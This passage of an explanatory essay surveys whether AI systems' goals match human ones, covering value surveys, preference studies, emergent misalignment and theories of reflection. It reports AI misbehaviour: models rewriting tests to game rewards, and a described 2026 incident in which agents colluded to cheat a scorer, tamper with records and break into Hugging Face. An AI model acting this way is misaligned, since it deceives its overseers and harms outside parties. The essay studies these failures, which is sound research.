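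That example depends on the learner being human. Children absorb their neighbours' morals partly because natural selection made them care what other people think. Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the idea of raising an AI like a child by saying that human culture had its effects by acting on human brains, and that another species would have reacted differently to the same events. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers using human social and moral drives as a starting point for the motives of a future brain-like AI, but says that writing code for good motives is an unsolved problem.

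Direct control of the weights is still an advantage, because developers can correct almost any behaviour they can notice and score. It helps much less when two desires produce the same behaviour. If raters give a model's honest answers and its merely convincing ones the same scores, gradient descent will not favour honesty, however finely it can adjust the weights. To train for honesty, developers need examples where raters can tell the difference.

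### Concepts that come before motives

Carlsmith (2025) discusses another weak point in the comparison with evolution in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay partly about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Natural selection couldn't have pointed human motives at genetic fitness, because humans lacked that concept until recently. A language model, however, learns what "honest", "helpful" and "harmless" mean from human text early in training. When developers later reward it for honest answers, its motives can form around a concept it already has. This may matter because gradient descent works by small changes, and linking behaviour to a concept the network already uses may take a smaller change than building something new.

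John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, developed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which gives a more general reason to expect shared concepts. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure, are usually enough to predict its effect on anything outside the box. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the world can be summarized briefly in this way, and that everyday human concepts, such as "tree", are largely made of these summaries. Because the summaries depend more on the world than on the mind, very different minds should arrive at roughly the same ones.

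Researchers who look inside current models often find concepts that people can recognise. Carlsmith says this is less surprising if those concepts mark real divisions in nature, but he warns of a strong selection effect in the evidence.

It isn't clear that values are natural abstractions in the way temperature is. Honesty is a good candidate, because any AI that deals with people can use the distinction between those who mean what they say and those who don't. Kindness is a worse candidate if it depends on as many details as Soares thinks. This may not matter much for a language model, since the text it learns from already shows what humans count as honest or kind. Natural abstraction would matter more for an AI that learned mainly from something else, or in situations that no one has written about.

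Carlsmith accepts that an AI could know exactly what people mean by honesty and not care about it, just as biologists study evolutionary fitness without pursuing it. But he claims that early knowledge of human concepts makes those concepts more likely to end up structuring the AI's motives. The biologists are a poor guide to that, because they already had desires when they learned about fitness, while a language model gains much of its knowledge before it forms desires.

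The model also learns early what it means to sound honest, to flatter a customer and to get around an examiner. These concepts are as available to it as honesty is. Where raters make mistakes, "what the rater will approve of" predicts the ratings better than "what is true". Learning human concepts early therefore makes it more likely that people can understand an AI's goals, but doesn't ensure that they are the goals developers intended.

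The failures so far fit this picture. Carlsmith notes that when AIs have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly seemed to be pursuing recognisable goals, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He has not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a strange goal. Barnett and colleagues argue that the cases Yudkowsky and Soares offer as signs of alien drives are all distinctly human. For example, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", a name based on a real person. This is evidence that human text shapes what models do. It is less reassuring about what they might want, because the text also records cruelty and the love of power, which an AI could copy. Barnett and his co-authors reply that such behaviour is as rare in chatbots as in people.

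Carlsmith still finds it quite plausible that current AIs have strange underlying motives. He doesn't think those motives have to lead to disaster, mainly because an AI might follow instructions safely even if it doesn't want the same future humans do.

Developers can also use what a model knows about honesty, whether or not it cares about being honest. A model that recognises dishonesty can help to rate another model's answers and may catch some lies that human raters miss. This makes the rating a better proxy for honesty, although the model being rated could still learn which lies its grader misses.

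### When tasks count for more than text

Most of this case for overlap depends on AIs learning from human text, so it would weaken if other kinds of training came to matter more. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks today's language models are basically fine, mostly because they imitate human data. But he expects reinforcement learning to gain influence relative to imitation. He also expects a later type of AI to learn without this kind of imitation, as he thinks humans do.

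A standard formula shows how reward and imitation compete. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a model behaves in way *x* before reinforcement learning, and *r*(*x*) the reward for that behaviour. Developers can add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β is the strength of the penalty. The new probabilities that strike the best balance are:

$$p'(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

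The symbol ∝ means that one then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model initially rewrites the tests in 1% of its attempts at a programming task, which earns the full reward of 1. In the other 99%, it writes an honest program that passes half the tests and earns 0.5. With β at 0.5, the model would cheat about 3% of the time. With β at 0.05, it would cheat more than 99% of the time. A smaller β gives reward more weight, so the model can end up cheating often even though human text made cheating rare at the start.

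The formula also implies that reward leaves some behaviours unchanged. Suppose that half of the honest programs come with a warning about possible faults and that warnings don't affect the test results. After training, half of the honest programs will still have a warning, whatever the value of β. Behaviours are harder to separate in real networks because many of them depend on the same weights, so training a model to cheat on tests could change how it acts elsewhere.

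Christiano reached a similar condition by thinking about evolution. The argument he found most compelling against expecting AIs to be kind was that humans evolved their kindness before they were very clever. If selection had continued as humans became cleverer, they might eventually have become less kind. Developers do keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable, but he thinks continued training would remove kindness only if being kind put an AI at a disadvantage.

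Poorly checked programming tasks would probably damage a model's honesty more than its kindness, because a model can falsely claim to have fixed a program but seldom needs to be unkind to fix one. Training a model to beat people in negotiations, or to sell them things they don't need, would reward unkindness more directly. How many human goals a model keeps will depend on which tasks developers choose, how well they check the results, and how much reinforcement learning they use.

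## What has been measured in present models

We can't tell from how developers train a model which human desires it ends up with, so researchers have tried to measure them. The easiest method is to ask the model.

### Asking models about their values

Researchers can give a language model the survey questions that social scientists use to study human values, then compare its answers with the human averages. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested this method with the World Values Survey, an international poll, in three languages and for five countries. How closely a model seemed to match people depended on whether it answered immediately or reasoned first, and on whether Libovický took its most likely answer or drew many answers at random. Some set-ups overstated the match, and others understated it.

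Libovický also checked whether a model's answers to different questions are correlated in the way people's are. Someone who thinks religion is very important, for example, is more likely than average to disapprove of divorce. A model can come close to the human average on each question and still lack these correlations, in which case its answers taken together would not reflect the outlook of any actual person.

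Results also depend on how a prompt is worded. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares a standard values questionnaire with decisions in described situations, using five wordings of each prompt. Questionnaire scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average across wordings, while the decisions varied by 2.5%. So a model's decisions in particular cases seem to be steadier than its description of itself.

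When a model describes how it would behave, it may mostly be giving a reasonable guess about AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tests whether models can predict their own conduct, such as how often they will abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. Their predictions had some value, with a score of 0.24. But answers about how "capable AI agents in general" would behave predicted a model's conduct just as well, at 0.28, and other models' answers about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35.

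Survey answers are therefore mainly evidence of *understanding*, the first of the four meanings of overlap. They show that a model knows what people value and what they expect of an AI. To learn whether it holds any of those values, researchers need to look at what it chooses or does.

### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using pairs from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

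They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. Models don't always choose the same way twice, so each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

Here *d* is the average utility of *x* minus that of *y*, and *s* is the square root of the sum of their variances. Φ converts *d*/*s* into a probability using the normal, or bell-shaped, distribution. If *x* has an average utility one point higher than *y* and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

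A utility function can predict a model's choices well only if they are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the choices of larger models better. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

The larger models also agreed more with one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because companies train them on much of the same text. That text comes from people, and most people would recognise some of the shared ranking. For example, models generally rank saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt.

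Other parts of the ranking were less reassuring. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, made choices that implied it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

These exchange rates need careful reading because nobody asked GPT-4o whether it would sacrifice ten Americans. Mazeika and colleagues worked out the rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving *N* people of each nationality:

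$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

Suppose two nationalities have the same *a*, which measures how much the model's utility rises with the number of people saved. Their exchange rate is then *e*^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference between their *b* values. A rate of ten to one requires a difference of 2.3 if *a* is 1, but only 0.23 if *a* is 0.1. A model whose utility rises only slightly with the number of people saved can therefore seem to have an extreme bias when it has only a mild preference.

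Mazeika and colleagues also measured two preferences that bear on *coexistence*. Larger models tended to be more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, which is encouraging. They were also more opposed to future changes to their own values, although the researchers say this doesn't mean current models actively resist such changes.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated part of this work with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 50 of the outcomes. They asked for choices in five contexts. In one, the model got only the question. In the other four, it had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, but they did not tell it to play a different character.

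The overall ranking stayed much the same across the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in any two, where 1 means the same order. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and exchange rates varied widely. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Rewording the prompt had much less effect. In a related test, one of the models ranked countries. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%.

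Rankings of human lives, animals and the AI's own survival were especially unstable across contexts. For six of the seven world regions tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog, and for none in the other contexts.

Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it predicts the reader wants to hear. Either way, these results make it hard to say that a model places one fixed value on a human life. They are easier to reconcile with a broad ranking that models and people share, with saving lives near the top. Sharing this ranking would count as holding human values only if the ranking guided what a model does when nobody is asking it to rank things.

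### Whether preferred outcomes make a model try harder

Offering someone money for good work usually reveals something about how much they want the money. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tried a similar test on seven language models. First, each model chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. The choices were again coherent, in that utilities fitted to some of them correctly predicted 94% of the rest.

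Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other used one it had ranked low. Three AI judges, who couldn't see the promises, compared the results.

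Work done on the promise of a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%), which is about what one would expect if the promise made no difference.

The models could do better work when prompted to. Stressing the importance of the competition and the need to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer beat telling it that it was a "skilled" one 61.2% of the time. So the tasks left room for improvement that the judges could detect.

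Zhou and Ackerman's promises to fund something harmful did affect the models' work, even if a model has no reason to believe in an imaginary sponsor. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which the prompt promised nothing. The researchers had picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

This suggests that an aversion developers probably put there on purpose can affect what a model does in a different task, while a preference that shows up only in forced choices may not. That makes it less likely that GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities was a desire it would act on. It also makes humane-looking forced choices less reassuring, because the preferences behind them might not affect the model's other behaviour either.

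Zhou and Ackerman tested only effort on writing tasks. Mazeika and colleagues had asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. A model's ranking may therefore match its answers to other questions about what it would choose, yet not make it work harder for the outcomes it ranks higher.

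### Values in ordinary conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined which values appear in everyday use, when people ask an AI for help. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. A privacy system let Claude models label the values in each conversation without any person reading it. For instance, if someone complained about a mismatch between their job and their role, and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

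The labels covered 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%, followed by transparency, clarity and thoroughness. Huang and colleagues found an equivalent for every value on two standard lists of human values, but their order of frequency is odd by human standards. Few people would put thoroughness among the things they care about most, though they hope for it in people they hire.

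Claude's less common values depended on the subject. It brought up healthy boundaries when people asked for relationship advice and historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events. It usually supported the values that people expressed, but strongly resisted them in 3% of conversations. In those conversations, people tended to express values like "rule-breaking" and "moral nihilism", often while trying to get harmful material, and Claude responded with values such as preventing harm.

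These conversations are better evidence of *holding* than a survey, because Claude was responding to what people actually wanted and sometimes refused. But much of the agreement could come from Claude following the user. When Claude supported a person's values, it expressed one of those values itself about 20% of the time, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether that is a sensible response or flattery. They also say that conversations alone can't fully reveal underlying values, and that a Claude model may be inclined to see helpfulness in another Claude model.

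Claude also expressed some bad values, including "dominance" and "amorality", mostly in around 0.01% of cases. These labels helped Anthropic find possible *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its training. Even if Claude holds the values it usually expresses, some users may be able to prompt it to act against them.

### How a little bad training can spread

More training can change a model's values further than its trainers intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

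Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it also occurs with training data on other subjects. They trained each copy of GPT-4o on thousands of wrong answers about one subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed an intention to harm or control people, or that encouraged illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Copies trained on correct advice didn't become misaligned.

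Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a different model, which sometimes described itself in its reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona. Wang and colleagues also broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into about two million simpler patterns and found one that they associate with a toxic character. Strengthening that pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it in the retrained copies made them behave better.

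The copies seem to have moved towards a kind of bad character who often appears in human writing. This matters for the question of overlap because a model trained on wrong advice about cars could instead have acquired a desire that no human has ever had.

In models trained on insecure code, 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to remove the misalignment that Wang and colleagues had measured. A person's concern for others would seem shallow if training in bad car advice could destroy it and an afternoon of good examples could restore it. Models like these seem to hold values much less firmly than most adults do.

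In a newer experiment, a retrained model still represented honesty in much the same way but acted on it less. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Training on risky financial advice raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Before this training, the researchers had identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty. When they pushed the retrained model's activity in that same direction, its honesty score rose to 74–80% and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 20–25%.

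Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow training makes a model behave much worse on some questions than on others. They could partly predict which questions from the model's internal activity before the training, so some of the later behaviour seems to depend on what was already in the model.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that it is also possible to predict how far the behaviour will spread. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on others. The two rates roughly fitted a formula:

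$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here *p* is the rate of unsafe answers on each subject, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell-curve conversion that Mazeika and colleagues used. The slope *β* sets how strongly behaviour on the new subject follows behaviour on the trained one. If *α* were −0.5 and *β* were 0.5 (invented numbers), a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home-repair advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 56%.

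A similar line fitted different models and training settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues used four models to predict the fifth, the predictions were very good for flattery and less good for unsafe advice. They also flattened the line for unsafe advice, reducing its spread, by training only the last few layers of a network. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to predict a model's behavior in new situations from its behavior in familiar ones. However, the new situations were all questions from people seeking advice, so none gave the models much more power than before.

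### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers work on its premises for a total of six days to find out why. Two worked for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

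The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity challenges with an automated scorer, and each was supposed to work in its own isolated environment. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every challenge. They spent days trying to make the scorer accept such cheats, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of this work.

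The investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*), although it had first looked like an attempt to steal the answers. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible, according to another passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who follows language models closely. The agents seem to have prioritized learning how to trick the scorer over finding a real solution.

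In 2025, Carlsmith observed that misbehaving AIs mostly pursue recognisable goals, though he allowed that some of them might want power or survival for its own sake. The attack on Hugging Face mostly supports him, because the agents wanted to know how they would be graded, a goal familiar to anyone who has taken an exam. Greenblatt and his colleagues could draw on the agents' messages to one another and records of what they did, which are better evidence of motive than answers to a researcher's questions about values.

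But people can recognise an AI's goal without sharing it. Recognising it means that people understand the AI, while the first meaning of overlap concerns the AI's understanding of people. *Holding* human goals requires more than either. Many students cheat, but hardly any would break into an outside company to find out how an exam is marked. If the agents cared about honesty or other people's property, they cared more about the score.

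The agents' behaviour also bears on *coexistence*, since living beside others includes respecting the limits they set. Hundreds of agents ignored such limits, and they didn't need unusual goals to do so. About 500 of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack, but the totals alone don't show whether they objected to it or were busy with something else.

The attack is poor evidence about how AIs usually behave. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company hadn't intended to release. The agents were also taking a test that required them to find weaknesses in computer systems, so they had more reason to break into one than an assistant helping someone with a letter would.

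Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar effect on a smaller scale. A model that learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight, though it didn't become malicious in general. Training a model to put too much weight on passing may therefore be enough to cause serious problems, even if the model never becomes broadly malicious.

### How much good behaviour can show

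In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI behaved well in every test anyone can think of, this would reveal fairly little about what it would do once it was much smarter and had far more options. An AI could act nicely 95% of the time for many different reasons, so it isn't necessarily 95% nice.

A test can show only what an AI chooses among the options it has. Suppose one customer service AI wants to solve people's problems, and another wants people to stop complaining. As long as solving a problem is the only way to end a complaint, both will solve problems. Only the second has a reason to disconnect the phone line, but nobody will find this out until it is able to disconnect it. *A shared best outcome*, the third meaning of overlap, depends on the best option available to an AI, so tests that offer a narrow set of options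 reveal little about it.

More tests of the same kind don't remove this difficulty. If an AI has no failures in *n* tests, and the tests are a random sample of the situations it will face, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.03%, so the AI could still fail 300 times in a million decisions. The limit doesn't apply to what the AI would do with options that none of the tests included.

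Carlsmith accepts that a wider range of options makes behaviour harder to predict, but he thinks people who worry about AI often weigh the evidence unfairly, treating strange behaviour in new situations as a sign that alignment is hard without treating good behaviour in new situations as a sign that it is easy. He argues that one can decline to draw conclusions from either kind of case, but anyone who counts the bad cases as evidence should count the good ones too.

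Probability theory supports him. If seeing bad behaviour would make us more worried, then looking for it and not finding it must make us at least slightly less worried. But the two effects need not be the same size. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that an AI has dangerous values, and that an AI with dangerous values would misbehave in a test 20% of the time, while a safe one would do so 5% of the time. The chance that the AI's values are dangerous rises to 80% if it misbehaves, but falls only to about 46% if it behaves well.

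So people can reasonably react more strongly to one attack than to one good result. Ten good results would lower the chance to about 15% if each came from an independent test, but ten conversations about cover letters are nearly the same test. We would learn nothing from the good behaviour of an AI that could recognise every test and pass it on purpose.

Current models have behaved well in many situations that nobody trained them for, and Carlsmith thinks being human-like mostly amounts to this. He compares them to image classifiers, which can make mistakes that no person would make. Those mistakes suggest that the classifiers process images in a strange way, yet the classifiers are often reliable enough to use on new images. An AI with alien motives might likewise behave well enough in new situations. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent that searches for unusual ways to get what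 it wants, because it may seek out the cases where its motives differ from ours.

How AIs behave in the closest available situations should therefore count for more than how they behave in easy ones. Huang and colleagues' conversations are good evidence about other conversations. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to AIs that can act together over several days, though it is a single case. Neither situation is close to that of an AI that could take control of the world if it chose to. Carlsmith sees a separate, unsolved problem in getting an AI to behave safely the first time it has such a choice. Current models reassure him mainly about AIs of intermediate ability that follow instructions, and he wouldn't trust today's methods to build an AI that could safely pursue its own long-term goals without limit.

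## Whether more intelligence and reflection would bring the goals together

An agent's *values on reflection* are the values it would endorse after learning more and thinking longer. Mistakes in training would matter less if an AI's values on reflection were closer to ours than its trained values. If they were further away, an AI that behaves well today could still come to want something very different. LukeOnline hoped that a sufficiently intelligent AI would act on what it understood. Tests on present models can't show what later ones would want after learning much more and examining their own goals.

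People often agree more about facts as they learn more. Two chemists who disagree about a reaction can run it, and the one who is wrong will keep making bad predictions. Much of the debate about AI and reflection is over whether anything corrects goals in the same way.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for fearing AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept both of its premises, but each in only one sense. The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control, which would require *general intelligence*, meaning the broad ability that humans have, only more of it. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which is true of *instrumental intelligence*, meaning skill at reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't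 follow.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In the usual story, this program could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. But it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this limit arbitrary. To think of the bribe, the program has to step back from the board and consider what else bears on its task. An adult playing chess with a small child does the same when she decides that the point is for both of them to have fun, and lets the child win. They ask why a program that can step back far enough to be dangerous would be unable to question its goal.

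In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could consider any idea a person can, but argues that it need not accept the idea. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese, because that belief is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go" to a program, it is also false that, other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking one. The program's intelligence would help it avoid that mistake.

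Häggström then asks what would happen if an AI did question its goal. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, which favours the goal it already has. There are exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI switches to ecosystems, and promises to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first AI would then rewrite its own goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

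This reply works well for an AI with one definite final goal. Häggström concedes that the reply is slightly circular, because someone who believes that reason can correct any goal would deny that a superintelligent AI could have a fixed one.

### What moral truth would have to do

Häggström says reasoning alone could change the paperclip AI's goal only if three things were true. Objective moral truths would have to exist, as *moral realism* holds. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them. And knowing them would have to make the agent act on them, which is a form of *moral internalism*. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds.

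These views have considerable support among philosophers. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true) accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks being a realist makes a philosopher more likely to reject internalism.

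Dung argues that even if a strong form of internalism were true, it would not protect us from an AI with harmful goals. Strong internalists hold that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Dung takes this to be a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how moral knowledge changes behaviour. For example, a professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give wise advice but not care at all about doing right. Strong internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that the professor makes genuine moral judgements. Similarly, an AI could explain why killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips. A strong internalist could say that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that would not make the AI any less dangerous.

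Dung similarly argues against Müller and Cannon that an AI could understand moral goals without holding them. It could be the best in the world at moral reasoning and still have no goal that gives it a reason to act morally.

The moral truth, if there is one, might also be bad for humans. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. An AI that acted on it would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Bostrom suggested that if humans could still choose the AI's values, they could compromise by having it convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave the Milky Way to us. So an AI that found the moral truth would share our goals only if we were willing to follow that truth too.

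### What the orthogonality thesis excludes

The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It rules out the claim that a superintelligence *must* be moral, but not the claim that almost every superintelligence people build will be moral. Someone who hates music could become a superb pianist, but few pianists hate music, because people who hate it seldom practise. A brilliant AI that cares only about paperclips might be possible but rare for a similar reason.

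The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other important features of a situation may depend on each other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, training that produced a very capable AI would tend to produce moral sensitivity too. Dung points out that this is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, though it conflicts with the spirit of the thesis. He replies that moral sensitivity is an ability, and an AI could have it without being motivated to act on it. It is also unclear how far evidence about psychopaths applies to minds that don't start with a human brain.

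Dung says a critic would have to show that some abilities require particular goals to refute the orthogonality thesis itself. There is little sign of this in current methods. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a system to maximise almost any reward, however pointless. Some systems that play video games have learned to go round in circles indefinitely because doing so earned points. But Dung leaves open whether only some rewards could produce an AI that solves a wide range of complicated real-world problems. If so, intelligence and goals would be partly linked.

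An AI's goal might change as the AI reflects, then settle at one of a moderate number of stable goals, each of which attracts the goals that start near it. This idea, which Häggström credits to Stuart Armstrong, lies between the orthogonality thesis, under which an AI could settle on almost any goal, and the view that reason leads every able mind to the moral truth, under which it could settle on only one. If the idea is right, developers would not need to give an AI exactly the right goal, only one close enough to a good stable goal.

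### An AI that has to learn what it wants

*Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) gives the most detailed argument that reflection would lead an AI towards human goals. It starts from the difficulty of specifying a goal for a computer. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that can never hold paper because the AI has turned all the paper and all the people into clips. Programmers couldn't settle every such question in advance, so the AI would have to learn what its goal means.

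Petersen suggests that an AI could learn its final goal by seeking coherence, adjusting its beliefs and its interpretations of the goal until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision. The proposal responds to the worry that a final goal can't be learned. If the AI corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it has no standard, the change is arbitrary. People seem to seek this kind of coherence when they work out what they really want. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value company over money, and we can describe this as a new goal or as a better idea of how to be happy.

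Coherence alone would not make an AI good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula, who wants as much suffering as possible. So Petersen needs a reason for the AI to take other people's goals into account, and he looks for one in what it means to be the same agent over time.

Petersen returns to Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a similar person, Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves.

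For software, it is hard to say who those future selves are. A program can copy itself, merge memories with another program or write its own replacement. Bostrom suggests that we might identify such agents by their continuing purpose, which he calls a "teleological thread". Petersen adds that this thread also runs back to an AI's designers. The paperclip AI's designers gave it its purpose, so it should ask why they wanted paperclips, and it would learn that they wanted to hold paper together. Their goals are also connected with other people's, and an AI that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethics.

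Petersen estimates about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, because each step of his argument is plausible but all of them have to hold. He also concedes that the argument would fail for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of one alloy in one precise shape and size.

The backward step seems the weakest. An AI could learn why its designers built it and treat this as merely a fact about its history. A daughter whose parents had her hoping she would run the family firm can understand their plan and still become a dentist. Petersen's first step looks stronger now than it may have in 2016, because developers train language models to be "helpful" or "honest", and words like these need a lot of interpretation. But an AI could also interpret its goals in a way that takes it further from human goals.

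### How reflection could separate similar goals

Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes one way reflection might change an agent's goals. The agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarians, who begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that seemed useful.

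Ngo expects early advanced AIs to pick up a mixture of values in training, most of which their users would approve of. An AI that valued human morality and cooperation with other AIs might systematize these values into benevolence towards all agents. But one that valued emotional connection with people and appearing trustworthy might conclude that it really wanted influence over people. Similarly, an AI's curiosity and liking for new tools could become a desire for power.

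An agent that systematizes its values has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls "conservatism". Ngo gives no formula for this, but a toy example shows how the balance could matter. Suppose an agent has 20 separate moral rules and could replace them with three principles, which would overturn four of its old judgements, or with one principle, which would overturn 12. Let the cost of each option be

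$$\text{cost} = j + wr,$$

where *j* is the number of judgements overturned, *r* is the number of rules or principles that remain, and *w* is how much the agent dislikes complexity.

| Option | Cost if *w* = 0.1 | Cost if *w* = 1 | Cost if *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all 20 rules | **2** | 20 | 200 |
| Adopt three principles | 4.3 | **7** | 34 |
| Adopt one principle | 12.1 | 13 | **22** |

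Three agents that began with the same rules and made the same judgements would end up with different values because they disagreed about how much simplicity matters. Each would also consider its own result the best, since each judges the process by its own standards.

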